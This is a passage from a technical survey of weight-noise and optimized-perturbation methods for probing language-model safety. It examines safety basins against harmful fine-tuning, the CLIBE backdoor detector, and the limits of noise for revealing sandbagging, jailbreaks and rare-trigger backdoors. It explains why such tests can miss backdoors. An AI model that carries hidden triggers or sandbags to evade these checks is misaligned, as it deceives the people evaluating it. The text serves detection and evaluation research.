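We can learn little about fine-tuning from the basin's width. Training on ten harmful examples raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's attack success rate from 0.2% to 85.2% on a set of 520 requests. Peng and colleagues point out that a random direction is almost perpendicular to the path of fine-tuning. In the model with 3 billion weights, noise with σ = 0.001 has a total length of 55 and causes a KL divergence of 0.2 nats. A move of length 0.063 along one of the sensitive directions causes the same divergence. A basin that looks wide in random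 directions can therefore be almost 900 times narrower in the direction of training.

Peng's group describes harmful fine-tuning as dragging the model out of the basin. When they mixed 100 safe examples with 100 harmful ones, the model kept refusing, which they describe as staying inside the basin. Since they define the basin by whether the model refuses, this description restates the result more than it explains it. They also propose using the basin's average depth along random directions to predict how well a model will withstand fine-tuning. Llama-2 scored higher than Vicuna on this measure (85.3 versus 73.3) and had a slightly lower attack success rate after training on ten harmful examples (85.2% versus 89.2%). Two models are too few to show that the measure is predictive.

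*AsFT* (2025) defines the basin formally, again using random directions, and tries to keep fine-tuning inside it. *Aligned but Fragile* (2026) finds that ordinary safety training can leave refusals vulnerable to weight noise, activation noise and storage at lower precision, so not every model has a wide basin. It proposes a second stage of training, restricted to the layers that matter most for robustness.

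### Searching for the right perturbation

Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *CLIBE*, also alter weights to find hidden behavior, but they choose the change by optimization. They test text classifiers for backdoors triggered by a writing style or sentence structure rather than a fixed word. A classifier with such a backdoor might label toxic comments correctly unless they are in the style of poetry.

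CLIBE takes a few ordinary texts from one class and searches for a small change to three matrices in one attention layer that makes the classifier give those texts a different label. It then applies the changed model to other texts from the same class. If nearly all of them get the new label with similar confidence, CLIBE reports a backdoor. The reasoning is that a backdoored model already has a mechanism that produces this label for almost any text, and the search only has to switch it on. In a clean model, the change tends to work only on the few texts used to find it.

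The method's AUROC averaged above 0.95 across three kinds of attack. Zeng's group also examined 49 popular classifiers from Hugging Face and found one that very probably had a backdoor.

Random noise would have much less effect than an optimized step. A step of length L along the gradient of a label's log-odds shifts them by L‖s‖, but a random step of the same length typically shifts them by only L‖s‖/√n. If the three matrices have 1.8 million entries in total, the optimized step is about 1,300 times as effective. The group's theoretical analysis of a simplified classifier proves that some small change activates the backdoor, while no equally small change has that effect on a clean model. It doesn't show that a random change is likely to activate the backdoor.

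Zeng and colleagues also report that backdoored models have a flatter loss, with smaller Hessian eigenvalues. But they measured the eigenvalues after the search had altered the weights, so the result suggests that the search ends in a flatter region when the model has a backdoor. It doesn't show that a backdoored model is in a flat region before the search.

CLIBE can try every pair of labels because a classifier has only a few. The group extended it to text generators that produce toxic output, but the tester still has to decide what kind of behavior to look for. There is no complete list of the hidden behaviors a chatbot could have.

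### What noise can and cannot expose

Noise is most useful against behavior that already affects the model's responses to the test inputs and that a modest shift can reverse. Examples include prompted sandbagging and some jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Peng's group found that small random changes to the weights could make jailbreak prompts much less successful, probably because attackers had tuned many of them to the exact model.

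A model that passes the test may still have changed a great deal. The test compares a model only with noisy copies of itself, so if fine-tuning has firmly removed its refusals, it will keep complying under small amounts of noise. The noise also moves the weights only slightly in any given direction. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) found that Qwen2.5-7B kept an average safety score of at least 0.9 under noise with σ = 0.003, and used such averages to derive a guarantee for fine-tuned models. Noise of this size has a total length of about 250, but it moves the weights by only about 0.003 along the direction of fine-tuning.

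The guarantee is correspondingly weak. If noisy copies of a model score p on average, and fine-tuning then moves the weights a distance L, a standard result on random smoothing says that the best guarantee p alone can give for noisy copies of the new model is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − L/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With p = 0.9 and σ = 0.003, this falls to 50% at L ≈ 0.004. The reinforcement-learning update in the earlier example had a length of 1.2, about 300 times too long for the guarantee to be of any use.

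A backdoor with a rare trigger is the hardest case. Suppose that without the trigger the log-odds of the hidden response are −10, and that noise shifts them with a standard deviation of 2. The noise would have to shift them by five standard deviations to make the response as likely as not, which happens for about one random seed in 3.5 million. Noise too weak to reveal the hidden response might well damage the model's response to the trigger, but a tester who doesn't know the trigger wouldn't see that damage.
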